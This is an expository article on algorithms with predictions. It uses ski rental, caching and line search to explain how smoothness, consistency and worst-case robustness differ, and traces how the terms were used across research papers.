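# Smoothness and worst-case robustness in algorithms that use predictions

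## The two guarantees, defined through the ski-rental problem

An algorithm with predictions, also called a learning-augmented algorithm, receives a guess about the part of its input that it has not yet seen. The guess usually comes from a machine-learned model that is right most of the time but occasionally badly wrong, and nobody running the algorithm can tell beforehand whether a guess is good. Researchers therefore prove two kinds of guarantees about how much a bad guess can worsen the algorithm's result. Smoothness limits the harm according to how wrong the guess was, while robustness limits it by a fixed number, however wrong the guess was. An algorithm can have either guarantee without the other, so people who deploy these algorithms have to work out which they need more.

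The usual first example is ski rental, a small problem about whether to rent or buy. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar, 2018) analyzes how a prediction changes the problem, and a corrected version appeared later under the same title (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024). The paper's two deterministic rules already illustrate nearly everything in the later dispute over the two guarantees, and the arithmetic is easy enough to do by hand.

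### Renting and buying without a forecast

A skier faces a season of unknown length. Each morning, until they buy skis or the season ends, they must choose between renting for 1 a day and buying for a one-time price of b. In *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026) treat the problem as a model of any choice between an irreversible investment and a recurring payment, such as a lease or a subscription.

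A skier who knew that the season would last x days would buy on the first day if x is at least b and rent every day otherwise, so the best possible cost is OPT = min{b, x}. The actual skier doesn't know x, so any plan they follow is an online algorithm, meaning one that must make decisions before receiving the whole input. The standard measure of such an algorithm is its competitive ratio, the worst ratio, over all inputs, between its cost and the cost of the best solution chosen with full knowledge. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and larger ratios are worse.

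One sensible plan is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on the morning of day b. If the season ends before day b, the skier has only rented, which was the cheapest option. If the season reaches day b, the skier pays b − 1 in rent and b for the skis, a total of 2b − 1, when buying on the first day would have cost b. The ratio is 2 − 1/b, which most authors round to 2.

No other fixed purchase day does better. Suppose the skier plans to buy on day M, and an adversary ends the season that day. The skier pays M − 1 + b. If M is at most b, the optimal cost is M, and the ratio is 1 + (b − 1)/M, which is smallest when M = b. If M is larger than b, the optimal cost is b, and the ratio is at least 2. So 2 is the baseline for a skier who uses neither predictions nor randomization. A skier who draws the purchase day from a well-chosen probability distribution can lower the expected ratio to e/(e − 1), about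 1.58, which Cardas and colleagues, in their review of the classical results, give as the optimum for randomized plans.

A rule that uses a forecast and guarantees only a ratio of 3 has a weaker worst-case guarantee than the skier could get by ignoring the forecast.

### What a forecast adds

The skier now receives a prediction y of the season's actual length x. The prediction error is η = |y − x|, which the skier learns only when the season ends. Kumar and colleagues assume nothing about where y comes from or how its errors are distributed. ALG(x, y) denotes what the skier pays when the season lasts x days and the prediction is y.

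Consistency is the competitive ratio when the forecast is exactly right, which is the largest value of ALG(x, x)/OPT(x) over all season lengths x.

Robustness: there is a number r such that, for every x and every y, ALG(x, y) ≤ r · OPT(x).

An algorithm is smooth if there is a function f such that ALG(x, y) ≤ f(η) · OPT(x) for every x and every y, where f(η) rises gradually with the error η.

The number r is the worst-case cap, and the function f is the error curve. Both are known before the season starts and before any forecast arrives, but f(η) can be computed only after the season ends, when the error η is known. This difference is one of quantifier order. Smoothness bounds the ratio for each size of error, with a bound that can depend on the error, while robustness requires a single bound that holds for all sizes. Smoothness therefore doesn't imply robustness, because f(η) can grow without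 limit as η grows.

Kumar and colleagues express these ideas with one function, c(η), the worst competitive ratio among all cases with error η. Consistency is c(0), a cap is any upper bound on c(η) that holds for every η, and smoothness concerns how c(η) changes as η grows from zero.

The definitions leave open how to scale the error and whether the error curve f must be continuous. In ski rental it is natural to measure the error relative to the optimum, η/OPT, because a miss of 20 days is minor when the best possible cost was 100 and enormous when it was 2. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), allows any such scaling and requires only that f never decrease. It does not require continuity, since some published bounds increase in steps. The formal definition therefore allows sudden jumps, and "gradually" is an extra requirement that people add for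 a curve to be useful.

The definition of consistency also varies. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) defines it as the limit of the ratio as the error goes to zero, while Kumar and colleagues use the ratio at zero error. The two definitions agree when the ratio is continuous at zero error. They differ when the ratio jumps as soon as there is any error, because the limit ignores how well the algorithm performs with a perfect prediction. Most later work evaluates consistency at zero error.

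### A skier who simply obeys

The simplest way to use the forecast is to assume it is correct. The skier buys on the first day if y is at least b and otherwise rents every day. Kumar and colleagues prove, by checking four cases, that the cost is at most OPT + η.

If the forecast y and the season x are both at least b, the skier pays b, which is optimal. If both are below b, the skier pays x, which is also optimal. If the forecast is at least b but the season is shorter than b, the skier pays b when the optimum is to rent for x. Since b ≤ y = x + η, the skier pays at most OPT + η. If the forecast is below b but the season is not, the skier pays x when the optimum is b. The excess, x − b, is less than x − y = η because y < b.

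Dividing by OPT gives an error curve of 1 + η/OPT. The curve starts at 1, so the rule has perfect consistency, and it rises linearly. The rule performs very well near the threshold. For example, if b = 100, the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 101, the forecast leads the skier to the wrong decision, but the mistake costs only 1.

If the price and the forecast stay the same but the season lasts 10,000 days, the skier rents every day and pays 10,000, when buying at the start would have cost 100. The error is 9,901, so the guarantee allows a cost of up to 10,001 and still holds, even though the skier pays 100 times the optimal cost. In a season of a million days, that ratio would be 10,000, and the guarantee would still hold. Polak (2026), in lecture slides titled *Algorithms with Predictions*, accurately describes blindly following the forecast as "consistent, smooth, but not robust".

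A real skier would notice after a few hundred days of renting and buy the skis, but they would then be following a different rule. Robustness requires designing such a rule, because the proof of the OPT + η bound does not require the skier to ever stop renting.

The simple form of this error curve depends on the forecast being a single number. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) study a skier whose forecast is a probability distribution over season lengths, while the actual length is drawn from a true distribution that may differ from it. They measure the error η by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, and they compare the skier with the best plan for someone who knows the true distribution. They show that no algorithm can keep its expected extra cost within a constant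 multiple of the error, even with an added allowance that grows as b raised to a power below 1. Their algorithm achieves an extra cost of order √b · max(η, 1), with a ceiling of order b log b. The ceiling took separate work, and they warn that without it, a skier who does not know the error and follows the rule blindly could lose an arbitrarily large amount.

### A skier who hedges

Choosing between the forecast and the break-even plan at random does not cap the expected ratio. Suppose the skier tosses a coin before the season, then follows the forecast on heads and the break-even plan on tails. In the season of 10,000 days, the expected cost is about 5,100, a ratio of 51, and the ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer. Zhao and colleagues note that, more generally, mixing in a robust plan at random leaves the expected ratio unbounded if the other plan has an unbounded ratio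 and any chance of being chosen.

What works is to change the purchase days themselves. Purohit and colleagues introduce a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, which the skier sets in advance, with smaller values meaning more trust. If the forecast is at least b, the skier buys on day λb instead of day 1. If the forecast is below b, they buy on day b/λ instead of never. (Both days round up to whole numbers.) The theorem is that the competitive ratio is at most

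min{1 + 1/λ, 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)OPT)}.

The first expression is the cap. If the forecast was at least b, the worst season for the skier ends on the day they buy. They have then paid at most λb + b, while the optimum was λb, a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. If the forecast was below b, the worst season lasts just until the later purchase day. The skier has then paid at most b/λ + b, while the optimum was b, which again gives 1 + 1/λ. The two purchase days are chosen so that the worst ratio is the same whether the forecast is too high or too low.

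The second expression is the error curve, and its proof uses the same cases. With a forecast of at least b, a season that ends before the purchase costs the skier the optimum, and a longer one costs at most (1 + λ)b. If the season reached b, then OPT is b. If it fell short, then b ≤ y = x + η = OPT + η. Either way b is at most OPT + η, so the cost is at most (1 + λ)(OPT + η). With a forecast below b, a season of up to b days costs the optimum. A season that runs past b and stops before the late purchase costs x, which is less than b + η. If the season lasts until the purchase, the forecast has missed by more than b/λ − b, so b/λ is less than η/(1 − λ) and the total cost is below OPT + η/(1 − λ). The expression in the theorem covers every case, because 1 + λ is never more than 1/(1 − λ).

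With b = 100 and λ = 1/2, the skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is for a long season and on day 200 if it is for a short one. Consistency is 1.5 and the cap is 3. The error curve is 1.5 + 2η/OPT, which rises above the baseline of 2 once the error η exceeds a quarter of the optimum and reaches the cap when η is three quarters of it. The table compares three skiers who pay 100 for skis, and the brackets show the ratio of each skier's cost to the optimum.

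| Forecast, actual season | Optimum | Obeys the forecast | Hedges with λ = 1/2 | Ignores the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days, 300 days | 100 | 100 (1.00) | 149 (1.49) | 199 (1.99) |
| 99 days, 101 days | 100 | 101 (1.01) | 101 (1.01) | 199 (1.99) |
| 100 days, 75 days | 75 | 100 (1.33) | 149 (1.99) | 75 (1.00) |
| 100 days, 50 days | 50 | 100 (2.00) | 149 (2.98) | 50 (1.00) |
| 100 days, 1 day | 1 | 100 (100) | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) |
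| 99 days, 10,000 days | 100 | 10,000 (100) | 299 (2.99) | 199 (1.99) |

Hedging prevents both of the obedient skier's disasters, but it can also be more expensive. If the forecast is 100 days and the season stops at 50, the hedging skier pays more than either of the others, having rented for 49 days and then bought skis for one day's use.

The crossing points at a quarter and three quarters come from the original proof. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) gives a tighter analysis of the same rule in continuous time, replacing the slope 1/(1 − λ) with 1 + λ. For λ = 1/2 the curve becomes 1.5 + 1.5η/OPT, which passes 2 when the error is a third of the optimum and reaches 3 when the error equals the optimum. This bound is tight. With a forecast of 100 days and a season of 75, the error is exactly a third of the optimum, and the skier's ratio is 2, apart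 from rounding to whole days. An error curve is a proven upper bound, so a steep curve can result from a loose proof as easily as from a fragile rule.

A smaller λ improves consistency but raises the cap. At λ = 0.1, the consistency is 1.1 and the cap is 11. As λ approaches zero, the consistency approaches 1 and the cap grows without limit. At λ = 1, the skier follows the break-even plan. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii suggest a small λ for someone with high confidence in the predictions and a larger one for someone risk-averse. The best choice depends on the prediction error, which the skier doesn't yet know when choosing λ.

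As b grows large, any deterministic rule with consistency 1 + λ has a cap of at least 1 + 1/λ, a result that Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, credit to Wei and Zhang. If the forecast correctly predicts a very long season, the skier must buy by about day λb to stay within (1 + λ)b. If the forecast is the same but the season ends on the day they buy, they have paid for the skis and the rent so far, while the optimum was the rent alone, so the ratio is at least 1 + 1/λ. The λ-rule is therefore Pareto-optimal in the limit, meaning that no other deterministic rule improves its consistency without worsening its cap, or the reverse.

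Randomizing the purchase day improves the trade-off. Kumar and colleagues' randomized rule has consistency λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) and, for expensive skis, a cap close to 1/(1 − e^(−λ)). The 2018 paper stated this cap slightly too low, and the 2024 version corrects it. Setting λ = ln(3/2) keeps the cap at about 3, as before, but lowers the consistency from 1.5 to 1.22. These bounds apply to the expected cost, so the skier can do worse in any single season.

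Kumar and colleagues also ran simulations. They set b = 100, drew the season's length uniformly from 1 to 400 days, and added normally distributed noise to the true length to make the forecast. Over 10,000 trials at each noise level, the deterministic rule with λ = 1/2 had a better average ratio than the best randomized plan without predictions, until the standard deviation of the noise passed 200 days, twice the price of the skis. These results are encouraging for ordinary forecast errors, but they give no evidence about extreme ones, such as a forecast of 99 days followed by a season of 10,000, because the noise was centred on the truth and no season lasted more than 400 days.

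### Which guarantee implies which

A proved error curve that stays below some number at every size of error implies robustness, because that number is a cap. An unbounded curve does not imply robustness, a point Zhao and colleagues make in a remark headed "Smoothness is not robustness".

A rule's ratio can also have a cap even when its error bound grows without limit. The bound 1.5 + 2η/OPT grows without limit as η/OPT increases, but the ratio of the rule it describes never exceeds 3. A separate argument about purchase days proves this cap, and the theorem takes the minimum of the two independently proved bounds. No such argument exists for the obedient skier, because the ratio grows without limit as the season lengthens to 10,000 days and beyond.

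Sometimes the problem itself limits the error, so even a bound that grows with the error has a cap. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii's example is looking up an item in a sorted list of n entries with a predicted position. The search starts at the prediction and widens in doubling steps, so it takes about 2 log η comparisons when the prediction is off by η places. No prediction can be off by more than n places, so the search takes at most about twice the log n comparisons of ordinary binary search. Ski rental with a longest possible season shows that such a cap may be worth little. If no season exceeds 365 days and skis cost 100, the obedient skier pays at most 100 times the optimal cost, which happens when they buy on the first morning and the season ends that evening.

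Conversely, every cap is trivially an error curve. For example, the constant function f(η) = 3 satisfies the formal definition of smoothness for the hedging skier. But it gives the same value whether the forecast missed by a day or a decade, so it doesn't help anyone who expects small errors.

A capped rule can still react sharply to a small error, as a slight change to the λ-rule shows. Suppose that after a forecast below b, the skier buys on day b instead of waiting until day b/λ. Li and colleagues point out that, for such forecasts, this is the best choice for both consistency and the cap, because the skier still pays the optimum when the forecast is right and the worst ratio drops from 1 + 1/λ to 2 − 1/b. But waiting until day b/λ makes the rule smoother. With b = 100, a forecast of 99 and a season of 100 days, the skier who waits rents for all 100 days and pays the optimum, while the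 skier who buys on day 100 pays 199 because the forecast was off by one day.

Benomar and Perchet measured the effect with skis priced at 10 and λ = 1/2. The altered rule's worst ratio jumped from 1.5 with a perfect forecast to about 1.7 as soon as there was any error, still well below the rule's cap of 3. However, the same rule tended to have the better average when errors were large. For some other problems, researchers have found algorithms that are fully brittle. Their ratio never exceeds the cap, but an arbitrarily small error can raise it all the way there.

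## Why the two guarantees are confused

The word "robust" originally referred to the error curve, as in Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's *Competitive Caching with Machine Learned Advice* (2018), which set out a formal model of algorithms with predictions. Kumar and colleagues used it for the worst-case cap later that year. Nearly everyone has followed them, but still cites the caching paper for the term, even though that paper uses it differently. The confusion also arises because authors often state both guarantees in a single formula, and because one guarantee implies the other in some of the standard teaching examples.

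### How "robust" changed its meaning

In the caching problem, a computer's fast memory, the cache, holds k pages. A request for any other page is a miss, which costs 1 and forces the algorithm to evict something to make room. The predictor estimates when the next request for each page will arrive. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii define three properties in terms of c(η), the worst ratio at error η:

- An algorithm is β-consistent if c(0) = β.
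- It is α-robust, for a function α, if c(η) never falls as the error grows and is at most a constant multiple of α(η).
- It is γ-competitive if c(η) ≤ γ for every η.

Most authors now call α-robustness "smoothness" and γ-competitiveness "robustness". When Lykouris and Vassilvitskii revised their paper in August 2020, they rewrote the three definitions as Definitions 4 to 6 and measured the error relative to the optimum, but they kept the original names.

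Lykouris and Vassilvitskii use the terms inconsistently even in the original paper. In the introduction, they ask how to combine machine learning with "the robustness of online algorithms", meaning protection against the worst case. A later theorem combines an α-robust caching algorithm with a γ-competitive one and preserves both guarantees up to a factor of 9. In the next sentence, they call the α-robust algorithm "consistent".

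Kumar and colleagues call an algorithm γ-robust if c(η) ≤ γ for all η. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii use the same condition in their caching paper to define γ-competitive. Kumar and colleagues credit them with introducing the concepts of robustness and consistency, but don't mention that the meaning of robustness has changed.

The obedient skier is robust under one definition but not the other. Its error curve is linear, so by the caching paper's older definition the rule is α-robust with a linear α. Kumar and colleagues, who use a different definition, describe the same rule in a heading as "consistent, non-robust". The older definition would have been of little use for ski rental, because it ignores constant factors and the hedging skier's ratio always stays between 1 and 3.

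By June 2020, Vassilvitskii, who co-wrote the 2018 caching paper, was also using the newer meaning of robustness. He and Mitzenmacher defined β-robustness as a cap that holds for arbitrarily bad predictions, and they attributed the notion to the caching paper. But the revised caching paper, which he also co-wrote, still defined robustness as a function of the error two months later.

In *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020), Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues instead credit the ski-rental paper with first defining consistency and robustness in this context. They also warn that the definitions differ slightly between papers, which often makes results hard to compare directly.

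### How the error curve came to be called smoothness

Once "robust" referred to the cap on worst-case performance, there was no name for the curve relating performance to prediction error. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii aim to tie an algorithm's performance to its predictor's accuracy, but they name only consistency and robustness. Antoniadis and colleagues include the curve in consistency. Their definition requires performance to improve as predictions become more accurate and to be close to optimal when predictions are perfect.

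The term "smoothness" was in use by October 2020. Bamas, Maggiori and colleagues (2020) list consistency, robustness and smoothness as separate properties in *Learning Augmented Energy Minimization via Speed Scaling*. They call an algorithm smooth if its cost is at most c · OPT + f(error), where c is the consistency and f is zero when the error is zero.

Bamas and colleagues also obtain smoothness and robustness from different parts of their construction. In the problem they study, a server must finish each job within a fixed time, and its power use grows steeply with its speed. An algorithm called LAS-Trust plans the best schedule for the predicted jobs and spreads any unpredicted work evenly over the time allowed for it. They describe this algorithm as consistent and smooth, but not robust. A separate procedure, Robustify, provides robustness by averaging each job's speed over a short window,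 so that the speed never exceeds a fixed multiple of what a simple prediction-free schedule would use.

Other researchers took longer to treat the curve as a property in its own right. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) formally defines consistency and robustness, then says informally that its algorithm's performance "degrades gracefully". *On Dynamic Graph Algorithms with Predictions* (van den Brand, Forster and colleagues, 2023) lists smoothness as one of three typical goals. *Complexity Classes for Online Problems with and without Predictions* (Berg, Boyar and colleagues, June 2026) still introduced it as a further desire, "often referred to as smoothness". The table shows each group's wording.

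| Work | Ratio with a perfect prediction | Error curve | Cap for every prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018 | consistent | robust | competitive |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2018 | consistent | no name | robust |
| Antoniadis and colleagues, 2020 | consistent | part of "consistent" | robust |
| Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020 | consistent, defined as a limit | no name | robust |
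| Bamas and colleagues, 2020 | consistent | smooth | robust |
| Rutten and colleagues, 2022 | consistent | "degrades gracefully", undefined | robust |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | consistent | smooth, or error-dependent | robust |

### Two definitions of consistency

Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii define consistency by the limit of the ratio as the error approaches zero. This is a stronger requirement than a bound on the ratio at zero error, although the table uses "consistent" for both. Benomar and Perchet analyze an algorithm from Angelopoulos that meets the weaker requirement but not the stronger one. A searcher on an infinite line looks for a target at an unknown distance in an unknown direction. Without predictions, the best deterministic strategy is to walk out and back in alternating directions, doubling the distance each time, which gives a ratio of 9. Given a predicted position,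 the searcher scales this strategy so that one turning point falls exactly on the prediction.

Suppose the prediction is 100 steps to the right. If the target is there, the searcher spends about 200 steps on shorter trips and then walks 100 to the target, a ratio of 3. If the target is at 101, the searcher turns back one step short of it, walks 200 steps to the left of the start and 200 back, and reaches the target after about 900 steps. The ratio is then almost 9, and it gets closer to 9 the less the target lies beyond the predicted spot. A target just short of the prediction causes no such jump. If it is at 99, the searcher meets it on the way out, and the ratio is still about 3.

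This algorithm is 3-consistent when evaluated at zero error. The limit of its worst ratio as the error shrinks to zero is 9, so by Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii's definition it is only 9-consistent, a ratio the searcher could achieve by ignoring the prediction. For every brittle algorithm, this limit equals the cap, however good the ratio is at exactly zero error. Benomar and Perchet conclude that the cap is a brittle algorithm's only reliable guarantee, because real predictions are rarely perfect.

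An algorithm without a cap can do even worse. In the problem that Rutten and colleagues study, a controller chooses a point at each step and incurs a cost that depends on the point, plus the distance moved. A controller that always moves exactly where the predictor suggests has a ratio of 1 when the suggestions are perfect. But if the cost rises steeply around the best point, a tiny error in a suggestion can make the total cost any multiple of the optimum, so the limit isn't even finite. Rutten and colleagues instead choose a point that balances the current cost against twice the distance from the suggestion, which gives an error curve of 1 + 4η if the controller can solve each step exactly.

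Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii don't discuss the difference between consistency with an error-free prediction and consistency in the limit as the error goes to zero. Their informal description uses the first, and the formal definition that follows uses the second. Their ski-rental rule has the same consistency under both.

The limit also depends on how one scales the error. In ski rental, if one counts the error in whole days, no error lies between 0 and 1, so the limit is the value at zero. If one instead divides the error by the optimal cost, a one-day error becomes arbitrarily small when skis are expensive and seasons are long, and the limit can then differ from the value at zero.

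### One formula and some unusually kind examples

Many theorems bound the ratio by min{f(η), r}, as the ski-rental bound does. Antoniadis and colleagues prove a bound of 9 · min{α, 1 + 4η/OFF} for a broad class of online problems, where α is the ratio of a prediction-free algorithm and OFF is the cost of the offline solution that the predictor tries to imitate. This compact form can give the impression that the curve levels off by itself.

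In the caching paper, the cap comes from a specific instruction. The algorithm, Predictive Marker, begins by evicting the page whose next request the predictor places furthest in the future. If that page soon returns, the algorithm must evict another, and a run of such mistakes forms a chain. Once a chain grows longer than H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, the algorithm stops consulting the predictor for that chain and evicts at random. The resulting bound is

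2 · min{1 + 2√(5η/OPT), 2H_k}.

The square root comes from the evictions that follow the predictor, and 2H_k comes from the switch to random evictions. For a cache of 1,000 pages, the cap is about 30, and the error curve reaches it when the error is nearly ten times the optimal number of misses. Without the switch, the algorithm would still have an error curve, but its general cap would be k, or 1,000.

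Descriptions of smoothness often assume that the worst-case ratio is capped. Berg and colleagues describe a ratio that degrades gracefully from the consistency to the robustness, and van den Brand and colleagues describe an interpolation between the two extremes. A reader who learns the term this way will expect every smooth algorithm to have a finite worst-case ratio, but the obedient skier is smooth and its ratio is unbounded.

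Predicted binary search encourages the same expectation. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii use it as their opening example, as do Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii. It takes about 2 log η comparisons when the prediction is η places off. In a list of about a million entries, that means about 8 comparisons for an error of 16 places, about 20 for an error of 1,024, and only about 40 for the largest possible error, compared with 20 for ordinary binary search. Because the length of the list limits the error, the same formula gives a useful worst-case bound with no further work.

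(The break-even point at 1,024, the square root of the list's length, shows up a slip in the caching paper. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii write that an average error of √n can already improve asymptotic performance, but 2 log √n is exactly log n. The later chapter asks for an average error no larger than a power of log n.)

In van den Brand and colleagues' first example, the smooth algorithm is also robust in the worst case. The algorithm must multiply a fixed n-by-n matrix of zeros and ones by n vectors, which arrive one at a time. It uses fast matrix multiplication to compute the products for the predicted vectors in advance, then takes about n steps to correct each wrongly predicted entry. The vectors have n² entries in total, so corrections never take more than about n³ steps. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm without predictions can do substantially better.

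A bounded error doesn't always help this much. The same paper gives algorithms that track which points of a changing network can reach which others. Their query time grows as η², and van den Brand and colleagues state that they are not robust, because large errors can make them slower than the best classical methods.

When the goal is speed, though, there is a general way to add robustness. A computer can run the prediction-based algorithm and a classical one side by side and take whichever answer comes first, which takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone. For algorithms that must answer a sequence of queries, this preserves the guarantee on average, but not for each query. Van den Brand and colleagues observe that robustness is therefore rarely an issue for running time, but sometimes is for competitive ratios. A skier can't both buy and not buy the skis, then keep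 the cheaper outcome. Someone who comes to online problems from work on running time may reasonably, but wrongly, assume that a good error curve is most of what an algorithm needs.

The word "smooth" also causes confusion because it is used in two senses. Kumar and colleagues write of a "smooth trade-off" between robustness and consistency, meaning that both numbers change gradually as the skier adjusts λ. Van den Brand and colleagues use the same phrase for a running time that changes gradually with the prediction error. An algorithm can be smooth in the first sense but not the second. In the line-search algorithm, for example, the searcher can multiply the distance at each turn by a factor b other than 2. The consistency is then (b + 1)/(b − 1) and the cap is 1 + 2b²/(b − 1), so b = 2 gives 3 and 9, b = 3 gives 2 and 10, and b = 5 gives 1.5 and 13.5. Both formulas vary continuously with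 b, but for every b a tiny prediction error can raise the ratio from the consistency to the cap.

In the title of the paper by Rutten and colleagues, "smoothed" has yet another meaning, referring to the penalty for moving between decisions. *Parsimonious Learning-Augmented Approximations for Dense Instances of NP-hard Problems* (2024) warns readers that the smoothness of a polynomial is unrelated to the smoothness of an algorithm.

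Finally, Zhao and colleagues find that many papers report only the two endpoints, as pairs of consistency and robustness obtained by varying λ. Benomar and Perchet likewise note that most research concentrates on the trade-off between the two. Kumar and colleagues' theorem contains a full error curve, but the sentence summarizing it gives only the consistency and the cap. A reader who sees "3 and 9" can easily assume that performance degrades gradually between them. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) warns that algorithms designed for the best pair of endpoints may perform worse than others over a large range of errors, notably when the prediction is highly accurate.

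### Attempts to straighten out the terms

Van den Brand and colleagues call smoothness "perhaps the least well defined of the three terms", partly because some smoothness is automatic in their setting. If an algorithm that knows all the updates in advance is much faster than one that doesn't, it can restart whenever an update differs from the prediction and still be faster after a moderate number of mistakes. So calling an algorithm smooth conveys little unless one also knows how quickly its performance worsens as the prediction error grows. For the η² query time, they prove that no exponent below 2 is possible without much slower updates, assuming the conjecture about matrix-vector products.

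Zhao and colleagues correct the confusion most clearly, stating that smoothness is not robustness. They add that a worst-case bound requires a construction suited to the problem, such as blending the algorithm with a prediction-free baseline or adding a formally analyzed fallback. When an algorithm switches between two others, the proof must also account for the state it is in after each switch. The survey also notes that the term "smoothness" is not fully standardized, and cites a narrower notion called discrete-smoothness as an example.

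An algorithm can still meet the formal definitions of smoothness when its only guarantee for imperfect predictions is a worst-case cap. *Parsimonious Learning-Augmented Approximations* requires the error curve to be continuous, but doesn't require it to equal the consistency at zero error. The line-search algorithm meets that definition with a flat curve at 9. Zhao and colleagues allow jumps, so the same algorithm meets their definition with a curve that equals 3 at zero error and 9 everywhere else. A definition rules this algorithm out only if it requires the curve to equal the consistency at zero error and to be continuous there.

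## The case for putting the worst-case cap first

An error curve is useful to an operator only if they have some idea of how large the error will be. Researchers who put the cap first argue that nobody knows this when the algorithm must act, and that the way people build predictors makes large errors likely sooner or later.

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii gave the main reasons in 2018. Training minimizes average loss, so it may reduce error on most inputs by allowing much larger errors on a few outliers. The usual statistical guarantees also require new inputs to come from the same distribution as the training data, so they fail if the distribution drifts or an adversary chooses the inputs. The algorithm treats the predictor as a black box, with no information about its average error or how its errors are distributed. In online problems, a mistake can also affect later decisions, because each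 decision changes the starting state for the next.

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give the example of a company that uses a model of past demand to decide whether to reserve cloud servers for a year. If the model is wrong, the company finds out only after signing the contract. Rutten and colleagues point out that black-box models often come with no estimate of their own uncertainty, and call the lack of worst-case guarantees a significant drawback in safety-critical applications. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* that the hardest part of using machine learning in computer systems may be coping with failures after deployment, rather than reaching high average accuracy.

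Zhao and colleagues note that the prediction error usually becomes known too late for the algorithm to respond to it. An operator could put the error measured on last year's data into the error curve, but that error reflects last year's distribution. If the operator worries that the distribution has changed, they can plan only around a bound that holds for every error.

### How obeying the predictor fails in caching

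Caching is the standard example. If the whole sequence of requests is known, the best policy is Belady's rule, which evicts the page whose next request is furthest in the future. The obvious way to use a predictor is to apply this rule to the predicted times, which is optimal when the predictions are perfect. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii show how badly this can do when they are not, using a cache that holds two pages and a sequence that requests only three (a, b and c).

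The sequence repeats a block of 101 requests: a once, then b and c in alternation, 50 times each. When a arrives, the predictor puts its next request two steps away, but a doesn't return until the next block. From then on a has the earliest predicted return, so the rule never evicts it. (On the first eviction a and c are tied, and the example assumes that the rule evicts c.) Pages b and c take turns in the one remaining slot, so all 100 of their requests miss. The optimal policy evicts a at once and has two misses per block, one to bring a in and one to replace it.

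The ratio is therefore 50. The prediction for a is off by 99 steps, and mispredicting b adds 2, so the error is 101 per block, or 50.5 times the optimum. If ε is the error divided by the optimum, η/OPT, then the ratio is ε − 1/2. Longer blocks make both ε and the ratio arbitrarily large.

Evicting any page whose predicted return time has passed does not fix this. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii give a counterexample with a cache of three pages. Page d arrives once, followed by many rounds of a, b, c. The predicted times for a, b and c are always two steps too early, and no prediction is off by more than that. At every miss, one of these three pages is past its predicted time, so the rule evicts it just before its next request, while d stays in the cache. In a block of 50 rounds, the rule misses 150 times and the optimum misses twice.

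These examples use tiny caches, and the danger shrinks as the cache grows. Wei (2020), in *Better and Simpler Learning-Augmented Online Caching*, proves that the ratio of the obedient rule is at most

min{1 + 2ε, 2 + 4ε/(k − 1)},

where k is the number of pages the cache holds. For a cache of 1,001 pages, an error of 1,000 times the optimum gives a ratio of at most 6. The obedient rule is thus smooth, with quite a shallow curve in large caches, but it still has no cap. If the predictor wrongly reports that 1,000 of the 1,001 pages are due back at any moment, two popular pages will compete for the last slot for as long as the sequence lasts.

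### How Predictive Marker gets its cap

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's algorithm, Predictive Marker, adds predictions to a randomized algorithm from 1991 called Marker. Marker works in phases, and every page in the cache starts a phase unmarked. Marker marks each requested page and, on a miss, evicts a random unmarked page. Once all k pages in the cache are marked, the next miss ends the phase, and Marker erases all the marks. Each phase therefore covers requests for k different pages.

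A page is clean if it appears in the current phase but did not appear in the previous one, and stale if it appeared in both. Every clean page causes a miss. A stale page was in the cache when the phase began, so it causes a miss only if the algorithm has evicted it since.

The number of clean pages also gives a lower bound on the optimal number of misses. If a phase has q clean pages, that phase and the one before it contain requests for k + q different pages. No algorithm can hold more than k of them at once, so even the optimal one has at least q misses over the two phases. Summing over all neighbouring pairs counts each phase's misses at most twice, so the optimal number of misses is at least Q/2, where Q is the total number of clean pages.

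Each clean page starts one chain of misses by evicting an unmarked page, s₁. If s₁ is requested again in the same phase, loading it evicts s₂, and so on until an evicted page is not requested again in that phase. Every miss belongs to one chain, so the total number of misses is the number of clean pages, Q, times the average chain length.

While a chain is short, Predictive Marker evicts the unmarked page with the latest predicted return, so the chain can grow only if the predictions are wrong. When the algorithm chose s₁, page s₂ was also in the cache and unmarked, so its predicted return was no later than that of s₁. But s₂ actually returns after s₁, because the algorithm evicts it only when s₁ comes back. The same holds all along the chain, so the predicted return times are tied or in the reverse of the actual order.

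For m pages, this mismatch requires a total error of at least about m²/4, and the minimum occurs when the predictor gives every page the middle return time. A chain of ten returning pages, for example, requires a total error of at least 25. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii write S(e) for the chain length that an error of e can support, and they bound it by √(5e). The error curve and its square root come from this bound.

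The cap holds because the algorithm switches to evicting random unmarked pages once a chain is longer than H_k. Only pages that return later than the one just evicted can extend the chain, so each random choice removes, on average, about half of the remaining candidates. The expected number of misses after the switch is therefore at most H_k, whatever the predictions were. There are also at most H_k misses before the switch, so the expected length of a chain is at most 2H_k. For a cache of 1,000 pages, H_k is about 7.5, so the algorithm stops following the predictor after seven misses, and a chain has at most 15 misses on average.

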